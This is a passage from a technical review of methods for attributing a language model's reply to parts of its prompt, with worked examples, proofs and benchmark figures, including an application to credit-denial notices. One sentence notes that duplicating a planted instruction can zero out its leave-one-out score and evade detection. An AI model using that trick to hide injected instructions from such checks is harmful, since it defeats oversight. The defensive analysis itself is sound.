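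These measures can give different results for the same pair of replies. Suppose the model answers "Tuesday at three" from the original notes and "Thursday at three" from a perturbed version. The replies share their subject and most of their words, so embedding similarity may barely fall, while an entailment model should detect a contradiction. Now suppose the investigator deletes sentence C and the model answers "Tuesday". "Tuesday at three" entails "Tuesday", so the entailment score stays high and C looks unimportant. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also allow scoring in the reverse direction, which detects the missing hour because "Tuesday" does not entail "Tuesday at three".

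Text-only measures also miss changes in confidence. If deleting a sentence lowers the probability of "Tuesday at three" from 0.99 to 0.60, a model set to choose the most probable token still writes the same words, so every similarity measure shows no change. If the model samples tokens at random instead, its reply may differ between runs on the same prompt.

Despite these differences, some text-only scalarizers gave explanations close to those based on the mean log-probability, though how close depended on the model and the task. Monteiro Paes and colleagues had access to probabilities for only two small models, a summariser with 306 million parameters and Flan-T5-Large (2022) with 770 million. The replies were summaries and short answers, so the agreement may not extend to replies of several pages.

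### What to score when a model reasons first

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, and the investigator has to choose which part of this text to score. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, make the choice explicit in the value function:

F(x) = Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), summed over the positions t in a target span.

The span can be the whole response or any part of it, and the response itself stays fixed, as in ContextCite.

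Suppose the model answers the question about the budget meeting by first writing some reasoning Z, "The notes put the meeting on Tuesday and its start at three", and then the answer R, "Tuesday at three." By the chain rule of probability,

log p(Z, R | S, Q) = log p(Z | S, Q) + log p(R | Z, S, Q).

The last term is the score of the answer alone. It may hardly change even if the investigator deletes all the notes, because the model can copy the day and the hour from Z. All three sentences would then score close to zero. Their effect appears in the term for Z, because Z becomes improbable once the notes no longer mention Tuesday.

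Scoring the full response, as Liang and colleagues do in their tests of faithfulness, includes that effect. But reasoning can run to thousands of tokens, many of them phrasing, asides and abandoned attempts, so a prompt sentence that sets off a long digression may outrank the one that determines the answer. Averaging over tokens does not change the ranking, because it divides every sentence's score by the same number.

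The investigator can also have the model reason from scratch after each perturbation and record only whether it reaches the same answer. This is the most direct way to learn which evidence the answer depends on, but it takes the most compute because the model must generate a complete new response for every run. The reasoning can also vary between runs even when the prompt stays the same.

DeltaTrace avoids repeated perturbation. It runs the model once on the original prompt and once with a neutral marker in place of every token under study. It then divides the difference in F among the tokens by working backwards through the model's operations. The scores add up to the measured difference, and a negative score means the token counted against the response. But the method needs access to the model's internals, and it never measures the effect of removing one sentence. When two quantities inside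 the model change together, it splits their joint effect equally by rule.

### Reducing the cost of long prompts

Leave-one-out on a prompt of 500 sentences takes 501 runs. MExGen reduces this number by dividing the prompt into paragraphs, sentences, phrases and words, scoring the larger units first, and then splitting only a few of them. A fixed rule or the user determines which units to split.

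At each level, MExGen uses methods whose number of runs grows in proportion to the number of units. One, L-SHAP, approximates a unit's Shapley value by perturbing the unit only in combination with its near neighbours. Another, C-LIME, fits a linear formula as LIME does, but uses about ten perturbed prompts per unit, whereas LIME by default uses thousands regardless of the prompt's length. C-LIME also perturbs only a few units at a time, which keeps the text close to the original.

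Both methods save runs by testing fewer combinations of removed sentences, so they can miss the importance of a fact that the prompt states twice. Suppose sentences A and B both give the day of the meeting. If they are next to each other, L-SHAP can give A credit for the day, because some runs remove both. If B is on another page, no run removes both, and A scores zero, as it does under leave-one-out. C-LIME can remove any pair but rarely removes a particular one. With 100 sentences, 1,000 perturbed prompts and three sentences removed from each, a given pair is removed together in only 0.6 prompts on average.

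Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, speed up leave-one-out itself with four techniques that can be combined:

- Caching reuses earlier computation. A language model's internal results for a token depend only on the tokens before it, so a run that deletes the fiftieth sentence can reuse the stored results for the first 49. This saves about half the work and leaves the scores unchanged.
- Hierarchical scoring deletes whole paragraphs first and then tests single sentences only in the paragraphs with the highest scores.
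- Proxy modelling has a smaller model from the same family compute the probability of the large model's reply.
- Proxy pruning uses the smaller model to discard low-scoring text and the large model to score what is left.

Combinations of these techniques sometimes made leave-one-out 300 times faster or more for Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B (both 2024). At that speed, scoring a reply took about a thirtieth of the time needed to generate it.

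Hierarchical scoring assumes that deleting a paragraph has about the same effect as the sum of deleting its sentences one at a time. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, the correlation between the two was 0.97. The correlation can be this high even if the assumption fails badly in a few paragraphs with duplicated facts, such as a paragraph made up of two sentences that state the same fact.

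If A and B are in different paragraphs, each paragraph scores 0 and the program may discard both. If it discards only B's paragraph, deleting A from the shortened prompt lowers the value from 10 to 1, so A's score rises from 0 to 9 only because the program discarded its duplicate. Proxy pruning can have the same effect. Scores from a shortened prompt therefore don't always estimate the scores from the full one.

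### A guarantee for leave-one-out

Apart from caching, these shortcuts have no guarantee of accuracy. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) proves such a guarantee for leave-one-out under an assumption called stability. Its method gives each token i a weight wᵢ, anywhere from 0 (kept) to 1 (deleted), that scales down the token's share of the model's attention. The log-probability of the reply is then a smooth function φ(w), which can be Taylor-expanded around the full prompt, where every weight is 0.

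One backward pass through the model gives the first-order terms, which are the slopes of φ for all the tokens. A slope predicts the effect of deletion poorly if φ curves between 0 and 1, so the algorithm also estimates the higher-order terms. It measures how the slopes change along random directions, a technique known as sketching, and combines the measurements. It then computes the exact effect of deleting the tokens whose estimates are most uncertain.

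Stability requires that

‖T⁽ʳ⁾‖ ≤ α(B) / Bʳ for every B > 0 and every order r ≥ 1,

where T⁽ʳ⁾ contains all the coefficients of order r and ‖T⁽ʳ⁾‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares. For the result to be useful on long prompts, the bound α(B) must not grow with the length of the prompt. High-order effects must therefore shrink quickly, and longer prompts must not make them larger in total.

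For a stable model, the algorithm estimates all n leave-one-out values with an error proportional to ε, and with 99% probability, using a number of calls of order

√log(1/ε) / ε,

or n calls if that is fewer. Beyond a certain length, a longer prompt needs no more calls. Liaw and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound: an algorithm that learns about the model only through such calls cannot manage with fewer, apart from a constant factor. The lower bound does not rule out faster algorithms that use the model's structure in some other way.

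A call in this sense can take considerably more computation than an ordinary run, because it may return the slopes and several orders of their derivatives. It also requires access to the model's internals. The constant factors are large too. For ε = 0.01 and a 1% chance of failure, the settings in the proof give more than 100,000 sketches, so they save calls only on prompts with more units than that.

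Far fewer sketches may be enough in practice. Liaw and colleagues used eight per trial on one 12-passage prompt with Llama-3.2-1B (2024). They first computed an exact score for the passage containing the answer, then kept that passage in the prompt while they estimated the rest. The coefficients shrank over the first four orders, which is consistent with stability, but a single short prompt cannot show whether the total stays bounded as prompts grow. They acknowledge that deleting each passage in turn may be quicker when there are only 12.

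### Can a small model stand in for a large one?

AttriBoT's proxy techniques rely on a small model responding to deletions much as a large one does. On HotpotQA, Liu and colleagues found that the scores of Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters correlated highly with those of the 70-billion-parameter target. A proxy that discarded half the sources kept 90% of the important ones.

Chlenski and colleagues tested the assumption more broadly, with 11 models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. The models answered true-or-false questions about short passages from a dataset called BoolQ. For each question, the researchers recorded the log-odds of the two answers and how much the log-odds changed when they deleted each sentence of the prompt. They then compared the models in pairs using r², the share of the variation in one model's numbers that a linear function of the other's can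 explain. The medians over all pairs were:

| Questions included | r² for answers | r² for deletion scores |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer is "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer is "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| Correct answer is "true" and both models are right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| Correct answer is "false" and both models are right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

The first row suggests that models often agree on the answer while depending on different sentences. Much of this gap between agreement on answers and agreement on sentences comes from pooling true and false statements. Any two accurate models give true statements high log-odds and false ones low log-odds, so r² is high even if the models disagree about which questions are difficult. Among questions with the same correct answer, the gap nearly disappears, and it reverses when both models are right.

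For someone choosing a proxy, the level of agreement on deletion scores matters more than the gap. An r² of 0.451 leaves more than half of the variation unexplained. Repeated measurements put the ceiling at 0.913 or higher, so random noise is not the main reason. When Chlenski and colleagues deleted single words instead of sentences, the median fell to 0.168, although agreement on answers stayed at 0.719.

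AttriBoT takes its proxies from the target's model family, which may make their scores closer to the target's. The highest r² for deletion scores, 0.826, was between Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B, but these models are the same size, so using one as a proxy for the other would save no computation. Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5 14B, which differ in size, reached 0.561.

A proxy can be more reliable for finding the single most important sentence. In the third of prompts where one sentence supported the answer most strongly, Qwen2.5 14B identified the passage sentence with the most influence on GPT-4o (2024) 82% of the time, compared with 29% expected by chance and 63% for choosing by word overlap. In the other two thirds, Qwen succeeded only 47% of the time. This fits AttriBoT's result on pruning: a proxy can often find a decisive passage but may rank the remaining sentences differently from the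 target.

### Scores for groups of units

The methods described so far give each unit one score, even when its effect depends on other units. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". The praise comes from "never" and "fails" together, but a method with one score per word assigns positive sentiment to each separately.

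SPEX gives scores to groups as well. It writes the value function as a Fourier expansion,

v(S) = Σ F(T) × (−1)^|S ∩ T|,

where the sum runs over every possible group T and |S ∩ T| is the number of T's units that remain in the prompt. The factor (−1)^|S ∩ T| is 1 when that number is even and −1 when it is odd. The coefficients come from the measured values:

F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) × Σ v(S) × (−1)^|S ∩ T|, summed over all subsets S.

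For the budget notes they are:

| Group T | F(T) |
|---|---|
| none | 6.125 |
| A | −1.875 |
| B | −1.875 |
| C | −1.625 |
| A and B | −1.875 |
| A and C | 0.375 |
| B and C | 0.375 |
| A, B and C | 0.375 |

The coefficient of a single sentence is its Banzhaf value multiplied by −1/2. The coefficient for A and B together is as large as the coefficient for either one alone, because the two sentences duplicate each other. Adding this term to the linear formula raises the variance it explains from 71% to 97%.

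A prompt with n units has 2ⁿ groups, far too many to test individually. SPEX assumes that nearly all coefficients are close to zero. It runs the model on structured batches of perturbed prompts and uses the results of each batch to compute sums of coefficients. Because few coefficients are large, many of these sums contain only one large coefficient. To identify that coefficient's group, SPEX repeats the batch several times, each time switching a different fixed set of units between kept and removed. The switches reverse the signs of only some coefficients, and the pattern of reversals identifies the group. SPEX decodes the pattern with an error-correcting code of the kind used to recover messages sent over a noisy line.

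In the main experiments, SPEX used 27,648 runs for prompts of 37 to 92 units and 43,008 for prompts of 974 to 1,992. The number of runs grows slowly with length but is high even for short prompts. The same setting requires 16,128 runs for 8 to 11 units. Since 11 units have only 2,048 subsets, measuring every subset takes fewer runs for prompts this short.

Kang and colleagues measured accuracy by predicting the model's output on 10,000 random perturbations of each input. An R² of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average:

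| Task and model | Units | SPEX | LIME | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, DistilBERT (2019) | 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Film reviews, DistilBERT (2019) | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| HotpotQA, Llama 3.2 3B (2024) | 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| DROP, Llama 3.2 3B (2024) | 128–255 words | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| DROP, Llama 3.2 3B (2024) | 256–511 words | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.44 |

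DROP is a reading test whose questions require counting, sorting or arithmetic. SPEX was more accurate in every row of the table, but its lead varied from a few hundredths to more than 0.2. These results show how well each method predicts the model's behaviour when about half the units are randomly removed. SHAP often scored below zero on this test, as expected, because its importance scores are designed to add up to the value of the full prompt, not to predict the values of random subsets.

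*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cut the number of runs to about a tenth at the same accuracy. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues noticed that interactions are seldom large unless their parts also have large coefficients. The budget notes follow this pattern, since A, B and the pair all have large coefficients. In film reviews and image captions, over 80% of the groups formed by removing one unit from one of the most important groups were also among the most important.

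Decision trees learn this kind of structure well because each split builds on earlier ones. ProxySPEX fits an ensemble of trees to the results of random ablations, computes the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly, and keeps only the largest. About 200 were enough in two of the tests. For an input of 100 units, SPEX needs about 20,000 runs, while the settings tested for ProxySPEX would take 1,300 to 5,300. Butler and colleagues also found that the trees performed poorly on artificial functions with large interactions whose parts had no effect of their own.

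An interaction can suggest a diagnosis that separate scores do not. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini (2024) a version of the trolley problem, a well-known moral puzzle, in which the trolley is moving away from the people on the track and pulling the lever is pointless. The model chose the wrong answer 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed most of the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a harmful interaction among those two occurrences and the words "pulling" and "lever", which suggested that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle. That is plausible, but confirming it would take another experiment, such as rewording the puzzle without those four words.

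### What a ranked list leaves out

The Fourier coefficients show exactly which interactions a list of scores discards. The Banzhaf value of a unit is −2F({i}), so it ignores the coefficients of all larger groups. The Shapley value is

φ(i) = −2 × Σ F(T) / |T|, summed over the groups T that contain i and have an odd number of units.

For sentence A this is −2 × (−1.875 + 0.375/3) = 3.5, as before. A group of three contributes equally to the scores of its members, but pairs contribute nothing. Changing the coefficient for A and B together to any value would leave every Shapley and Banzhaf score the same.

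Suppose sentence A now reads "The budget meeting is on the same day as the audit" and sentence B reads "The audit is on Tuesday". The two no longer duplicate each other. Each is useless without the other. Reversing the sign of the coefficient for A and B, and resetting the value of the empty prompt to zero, gives invented values that fit this case:

| Sentences kept | Duplicates | Clues that need each other |
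|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| A | 6 | −1.5 |
| B | 6 | −1.5 |
| A and B | 6 | 6 |
| C | 1 | 1 |
| A and C | 10 | 2.5 |
| B and C | 10 | 2.5 |
| A, B and C | 10 | 10 |

In both columns the Shapley values are 3.5, 3.5 and 3, and the Banzhaf values are 3.75, 3.75 and 3.25. Yet deleting A from the full prompt changes nothing in the first column and causes a drop of 7.5 in the second. From these scores alone, a reader cannot tell a fact that another sentence repeats from a clue that is useless without another clue. Leave-one-out does distinguish the two cases, but only because it deletes one sentence at a time from the full prompt and does not measure what happens when more than one is missing.

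One remedy is to print the largest interactions below the ranking. For a pair, the joint effect exceeds the sum of the separate effects by an average of four times the Fourier coefficient. This average is −7.5 for the duplicates and +7.5 for the clues. Listing interactions works for a few pairs, but groups of three or four are harder to interpret, as Kang and colleagues and Butler and colleagues acknowledge.

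A ranking's top sets are also nested, so the top two units always include the top one. But the most damaging pair to delete may not include the most damaging single unit. Among the duplicated notes, C is the worst single sentence to lose, while A and B are the worst pair. No ranking can represent both facts, because any ranking that puts C first also has C in its top two.

Searching for a separate set of each size avoids this restriction. ProxySPEX solves an integer program, using its fitted coefficients, to find the r units whose joint removal it predicts would change the output most. Removing the units it chose changed the models' outputs over 20% more than removing those chosen from separate LASSO scores. JoPA, which Chang, Cao and colleagues introduced in 2024, also treats the choice as combinatorial optimisation and uses a probabilistic search to find a small set of prompt text that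 jointly influences the whole reply. A separate search for each size could return C as the most damaging single deletion and A and B as the most damaging pair, but the reader would get several sets instead of one ranking.

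## Mathematical results on what a ranking can tell us

The duplicate notes and the paired clues in the previous section have identical Shapley values, although deleting sentence A changes nothing for the duplicate notes and a lot for the paired clues. Those values were invented, but researchers have proved that equal scores can hide different behaviour in broad classes of models. Others have proved that scores are informative when the model is simple enough.

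### Equal scores and opposite behaviour

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider a user who sees only the attribution scores and wants to know how the output would respond if one feature changed slightly. Their main theorem covers every method with two properties:

- Complete: the scores add up to the model's output for the actual input minus its average output over a set of baseline inputs. This is a general form of the efficiency axiom.
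- Linear: if the model is a sum of separate functions, f₁(x₁) + … + fₚ(xₚ), each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

SHAP has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a path from the baseline to the input.

For a model that is such a sum, the two properties together fix every score. Feature j must get fⱼ(xⱼ) minus the average of fⱼ over the baseline, whichever method computes it. Take some models that read a single number z, with an input of 2 and a baseline of 0. The score is then f(2) − f(0), and the shape of the function between and around those points has no effect on it:

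| Model | Output for z from 0 to 1 | Output for z from 1 to 3 | Score at z = 2 | Effect of raising z slightly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | z | z | 2 | output rises |
| G | 3z | 4 − z | 2 | output falls |
| H | 2z | 2 | 2 | none |
| K | −z | z − 2 | 0 | output rises |

F and G have the same score but respond in opposite directions. H also has that score, even though small changes have no effect on it. K scores zero, even though it responds as strongly as F.

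The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the input, with some of the baseline lying outside that neighbourhood. It also assumes that the class of models is rich enough to combine a given local behaviour with straight-line pieces elsewhere, as ordinary neural networks can. Under these assumptions, Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any local behaviour and any score, some model in the class has both. The proof fixes the function near the input and bends it further away until the baseline average produces the required score, as G does between 0 and 1.

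So no rule for reading the scores is reliable for every model in the class. Suppose a rule gives the answer "rises" with probability h when the score is 2. It is right about F with probability h and about G with probability 1 − h. Its worst-case success rates for rising and falling models therefore add up to at most 1, and a coin toss that ignores the model also achieves a total of 1.

The theorem limits what a user can infer from the attribution scores. Sarpong and Commey summarise it as showing that no attribution method can have a small set of desirable properties all at once, but SHAP does have both properties here.

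A sentence in a prompt is either present or absent, so it has no neighbourhood of slightly different values. Bilodeau and colleagues expect their proof to extend to discrete features only if these take more than a few values. But interactions can cause the same problem in prompts. For example, two models might be given the same two notes. In the first model, each note alone has the value 2 and both together have 4. In the second, each note alone has the value 6, but both together have only 4, perhaps because the model's answer is less definite when the prompt contains two wordings. Each note has a Shapley value of 2 in both models, but deleting one note from the full prompt lowers the value by 2 in the first model and raises it by 2 in the second.

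Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first and then querying the model directly. Suppose the task is to find out whether the output responds at all when a feature changes by up to δ, and suppose the output can change by at most L per unit of the feature. Their test tries n random changes and reports a response if at least one moves the output past a threshold. It never raises a false alarm, and it detects a response of size ε with probability

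1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries give a probability of 92%. If ten features can change together, reaching a similar probability takes roughly 20,000 queries, because the queries needed grow exponentially with the number of features.

Direct queries often take less computation for prompts because each part of a prompt is either deleted or kept. One extra run shows whether the original reply remains probable without sentence A, and another shows the same for deleting both A and B. The number of runs becomes impractical only when the question covers every combination of deletions.

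### Whether typical models behave like the worst case

The theorem concerns the worst model in a class, while an investigator has one particular trained model. Bilodeau and colleagues reply to this objection with a calculation and an experiment.

The calculation uses models of the form f(x) = axⁿ − x, which are too simple for the theorem to apply. Here n is fixed and a comes from a standard normal distribution. The paper states that at x = 1 the score and the slope have opposite signs in at least a quarter of these models, provided that the average of Xⁿ over the baseline is between 1/2 and 1. The proof also assumes that the average of X is zero. The statement omits this condition, and the result can fail without it. For n = 2, the signs differ in 31% of the models when the baseline is equally likely to be 0.8 or −0.8, but in only about 2% when the baseline is fixed at 0.8.

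The corrected result still shows how much depends on the baseline. A baseline of 0.8 is close to the input, so the difference between the two outputs is a good guide to the slope. If the baseline includes −0.8, the difference also reflects the model's behaviour far from the input. For a prompt, the baseline is usually the empty context, which is as far from the full prompt as deletion can go.

The researchers trained ten small neural networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. They tested whether importance methods could be used to predict if raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. They found the true answers by varying the feature within 10% of its range in either direction. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every test. Simpler local methods, including LIME,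 sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on the images.

The failure therefore also occurs outside contrived functions. But none of the datasets contained text, and moving a number by a tenth of its range is different from removing a sentence, so we can't use the experiment to estimate how often a prompt ranking misleads.

### Models simple enough for one score per word

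The theorem assumes a rich class of models. If the model is known to be linear, all the methods in the experiment recover its behaviour exactly. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) examines how far LIME can be trusted on simple models of text. It studies the default software without the step that limits the explanation to K words. This software deletes all occurrences of a word together, so remaining copies cannot mask the word's importance, but a remaining paraphrase can.

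They first proved that the coefficients settle around fixed values as the number of perturbed texts grows, provided that the model's output is bounded. Their guarantee requires a number of texts proportional to

d⁹ × e^(10/ν²),

where d is the number of distinct words and ν is the bandwidth, which sets how quickly LIME's weights fall as it deletes more words. At the default ν = 0.25, the exponential factor alone exceeds 10⁶⁹. LIME's default is 5,000 texts. The bound is evidently far too pessimistic, since 100 repeated runs with default settings agreed well with the predicted coefficients, but the theorem itself offers no assurance at practical sample sizes.

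The fixed values have an exact formula. When the bandwidth is large and the text has many distinct words, the coefficient of word j is approximately proportional to

average output when j is present − (1/d) × Σ (average output when k is present),

where the sum runs over the other words k. A word therefore scores highly if the output tends to be higher when it is present than when other words are.

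On simple models this gives sensible explanations. If a classifier only checks whether one word is present, that word gets a coefficient of 1 and every other word gets 0. Mardaoui and Garreau also considered a classifier that returns 1 if a review contains "food" or both "about" and "everything". For a long review and a large bandwidth, their formula gives about 0.7 for "food", 0.2 for each of the other two words, and nearly 0 for the rest. For a linear model, a word's coefficient is about 1.36 times the product of its weight in the model and its frequency score in the text.

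The sign of a LIME coefficient can depend on the bandwidth ν. In one experiment, the coefficient of "came" was negative at ν = 0.1 and positive above 0.2, and Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose ν. Anyone who relies on the sign should at least check that it stays the same at other bandwidths.

*Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (2024) proves that even simple transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, cannot represent a formula that gives each token a fixed weight and adds up the weights, except in trivial cases. This is because softmax makes the attention paid to all the tokens add up to 1. In a toy example, a layer outputs the average of its tokens' values. If "good" and "fine" each have the value 2, the two words together give 2, while an additive formula would give 4.

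The paper concludes that one score per token cannot describe such models well. That goes somewhat further than the proof, because a function that is not exactly additive may still be nearly additive. In the tests by Kang and colleagues described earlier, one score per unit captured a substantial part of a language model's behaviour but also missed a substantial part.

### How much credit a copy deserves

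Repetition is a common way for prompts to depart from additivity, and the standard scores treat it very differently. Suppose the budget notes contain sentence C, which gives the hour, and one, two or three copies of the sentence that gives the day. One copy is enough for the model, and further copies add nothing. The scores are:

| Copies of the day | Shapley: each copy | Shapley: C | Leave-one-out: each copy | Leave-one-out: C |
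|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 9 | 4 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 3.25 | 0 | 4 |

Shapley values divide the credit for the day among its copies. With three copies, each copy's share falls below C, so the hour ranks first even though the day matters as much to the reply as before. Under leave-one-out, the hour already ranks first with two copies.

*Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* defends giving copies no credit. It proposes a score called RISE, unrelated to the image method of the same name. The score starts from the conditional mutual information

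Δᵢ = I(Cᵢ; T | all other units),

which measures how much learning unit Cᵢ would reduce uncertainty about the model's output T for someone who already knew the rest of the prompt. Dividing each Δᵢ by the sum over all units gives scores that add up to 1. If two units are exact copies, anyone who knows one already knows the other, so both have Δ = 0 and both score zero.

This proof assumes a population of prompts in which the units vary. In a single fixed prompt nothing varies, so there is no uncertainty to reduce. An investigator therefore has to estimate the score from many prompts or introduce the variation artificially. In practice the result may be close to leave-one-out. On 30 test prompts with GPT-2 (2019), the paper reports identical figures for the two methods on both of its measures.

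The theory also contains a contradiction. Another proposition in the paper states that adding a redundant unit leaves the scores of the original units unchanged, but adding a copy of sentence A, which is redundant, lowers A's score to zero. The proposition holds only if the new unit does not make any of the original units redundant. The paper argues that a safety instruction repeated five times should be as important as one stated once, but under the paper's scoring method, the instruction's score falls to zero when it is repeated even once.

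A different rule does meet it. *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance* (2020) scores each feature by the largest contribution it makes to any subset of the others, and proves that duplicating a feature does not change any score. In the budget notes, each copy of the day gets 9, its contribution when added to C alone, and C gets 4, however many copies there are. The drawback is that each score comes from a single subset. If the measurements are noisy, the maximum tends to come from the subset where error most inflates the contribution.

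Each rule suits a different purpose. Leave-one-out and conditional information suit an editor who plans to cut a single passage. They are dangerous for finding planted instructions, because an attacker who plants the same instruction twice can bring the scores of both copies to zero. The maximum rule would flag both copies. Shapley values suit dividing a fixed total among several sources, such as a payment to the publishers of the documents behind an answer. However, a publisher could collect a larger share by submitting the same document twice.

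The axioms do not settle the choice. *Feature Importance* (2023) states that there is no clear reason why importance should add up to a total, especially when features interact. It also notes that correlation distorts Shapley values, as it does the scores from leaving out one variable at a time.

Copies also raise the question of which one to list first. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) considers classes of models in which, for any two features in a correlated group, one model ranks the first higher and another ranks the second higher. It gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking for such a class can be faithful, stable and complete. "Complete" here means that the ranking puts every pair in order, and does not refer to the sum of the scores. A faithful ranking must match each model's order and a stable one must be the same for all the models, which is impossible because those orders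 differ. The paper's solution is to allow ties. The theorem does not apply to a ranking for one fixed model, but a tie is still the accurate result when that model treats two sentences identically.

### Criteria of faithfulness that disagree

If different rules suit different purposes, one might hope that a test of faithfulness could choose between them. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that the tests themselves disagree. They compare three:

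- Infidelity is the average squared difference between the change in output that the scores predict and the change that occurs. Lower is better.
- Sufficiency is the fall in output when only the top-ranked units remain. Lower is better.
- Comprehensiveness is the fall in output when the top-ranked units are removed. Higher is better.

Their proof is an example with four features, which could equally be four sentences. The full input has a value of 20, and removing sentences 1, 2, 3 and 4 one at a time lowers it by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Sentences 1 and 2 alone have a value of 1, sentences 2 and 3 have 7, sentences 3 and 4 have 6, and sentences 1 and 4 have 5. Three explanations score the sentences differently, and the tests use single deletions for infidelity and the top two sentences for the other criteria:

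| Explanation | Scores for sentences 1 to 4 | Top two | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| Q | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| R | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation in the table is best on one criterion, and any two criteria rank some pair of these explanations in opposite orders. Adding a sentence never lowers the value, so the disagreement does not depend on the model behaving erratically.

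P scores best on infidelity because its scores are the leave-one-out scores, and the test consists of the same single deletions. Another explanation could score best if the test deleted pairs instead.

The conflict can arise from ordinary repetition, as in the budget notes. Leave-one-out ranks C and one copy of the day highest, while the Shapley values rank both copies highest. Leave-one-out does better on infidelity (0 against 8.5) and sufficiency (0 against 4). It does worse on comprehensiveness (4 against 9), because removing its top two sentences leaves the other copy of the day in place.

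Shanklin and colleagues locate such disagreements by breaking each criterion into three components. The comparisons are the altered inputs on which the test runs the model. The assessment is the rule for what counts in the explanation's favour in each comparison. The aggregation combines the assessments into one number, usually by averaging. For infidelity, the comparisons are perturbations chosen without regard to the explanation, and the assessment penalises the explanation for wrongly predicting how the model's output changes. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency each use a single comparison, which the explanation itself determines. Comprehensiveness counts a large fall in the model's output in the explanation's favour, while sufficiency counts it against.

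Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight published criteria in this form. They argue that the criteria measure different quantities, so better measurement would not make them agree. Faithfulness is incomplete as a requirement because it means that an explanation must be accurate but leaves open what the explanation claims. For example, an explanation that lists two sentences might mean that the reply depends on them, or that they are enough to produce it. Both claims are about the model's behaviour, and one can be true while the other is false.

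This argument works well for criteria based on changing the input. It is less conclusive about faithfulness in general, because the framework allows only tests that compare the model's outputs for different inputs, which excludes mechanistic faithfulness. Shanklin and colleagues limit their conclusion accordingly.

### The case of credit notices

How an explanation will be used can settle some of the open choices. US law requires lenders to tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons with Shapley values. Their procedure compares the applicant with an approved reference profile, divides the difference in the log-odds of default among factors such as credit history, and names the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues show that this is equivalent to choosing the notice that scores highest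 on a particular test of faithfulness. The test resets factors to their reference values and measures the correlation between how many of the named factors it has reset and how much the log-odds fall. Shanklin and colleagues then ask whether the legal setting justifies that test.

They find clear guidance on the choice of reference profile. The notice explains why the lender did not approve the application, and the official interpretation of the rules gives, as one example, a comparison with applicants at or slightly above the passing score. A reference near the approval threshold therefore makes sense. The bank's procedure allows such a reference, but its published illustration uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of every predictor.

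The setting gives no clear answer for factors that act together. Suppose a short credit history and high use of available credit raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only when both are present. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, independently. The Shapley values are 2, 2, 3 and 2.5, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the history or the credit use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the lender had the wrong figure for credit use, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

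Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve this problem but create another. Suppose a penalty applies whenever either of two factors is bad, and both are bad. Correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so neither factor is counted as important. The earlier problem has the same structure as the clues that need each other, and this one has the same structure as the duplicate notes. A lender that used either ranking rule for everyone would give some applicants misleading notices.

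## Repeated runs: is the ranking stable?

A lender that calculates exact Shapley values for a decision gets the same order of reasons every time, but an investigator who estimates them from a sample of perturbed prompts may get a different order on each run. Two rankings of the same prompt can differ because of different perturbations, different replies from the model, or different methods. More runs average out the first two effects, but methods that define importance differently will still disagree.

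### How many random orders are enough?

Suppose an investigator estimates the Shapley values of the budget notes from random orders. There are six possible orders:

| Order | A adds | C adds | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| A, C, B | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| C, A, B | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The differences average 0.5, which is the gap between A's Shapley value of 3.5 and C's of 3. But their variance is 17.25, and A beats C in only three of the six orders. If an investigator draws n orders at random, the standard error of the average difference is √(17.25 / n). The gap equals two standard errors when

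n = 4 × 17.25 / 0.5² = 276.

After only ten orders, C would still be ahead of A in more than a third of attempts.

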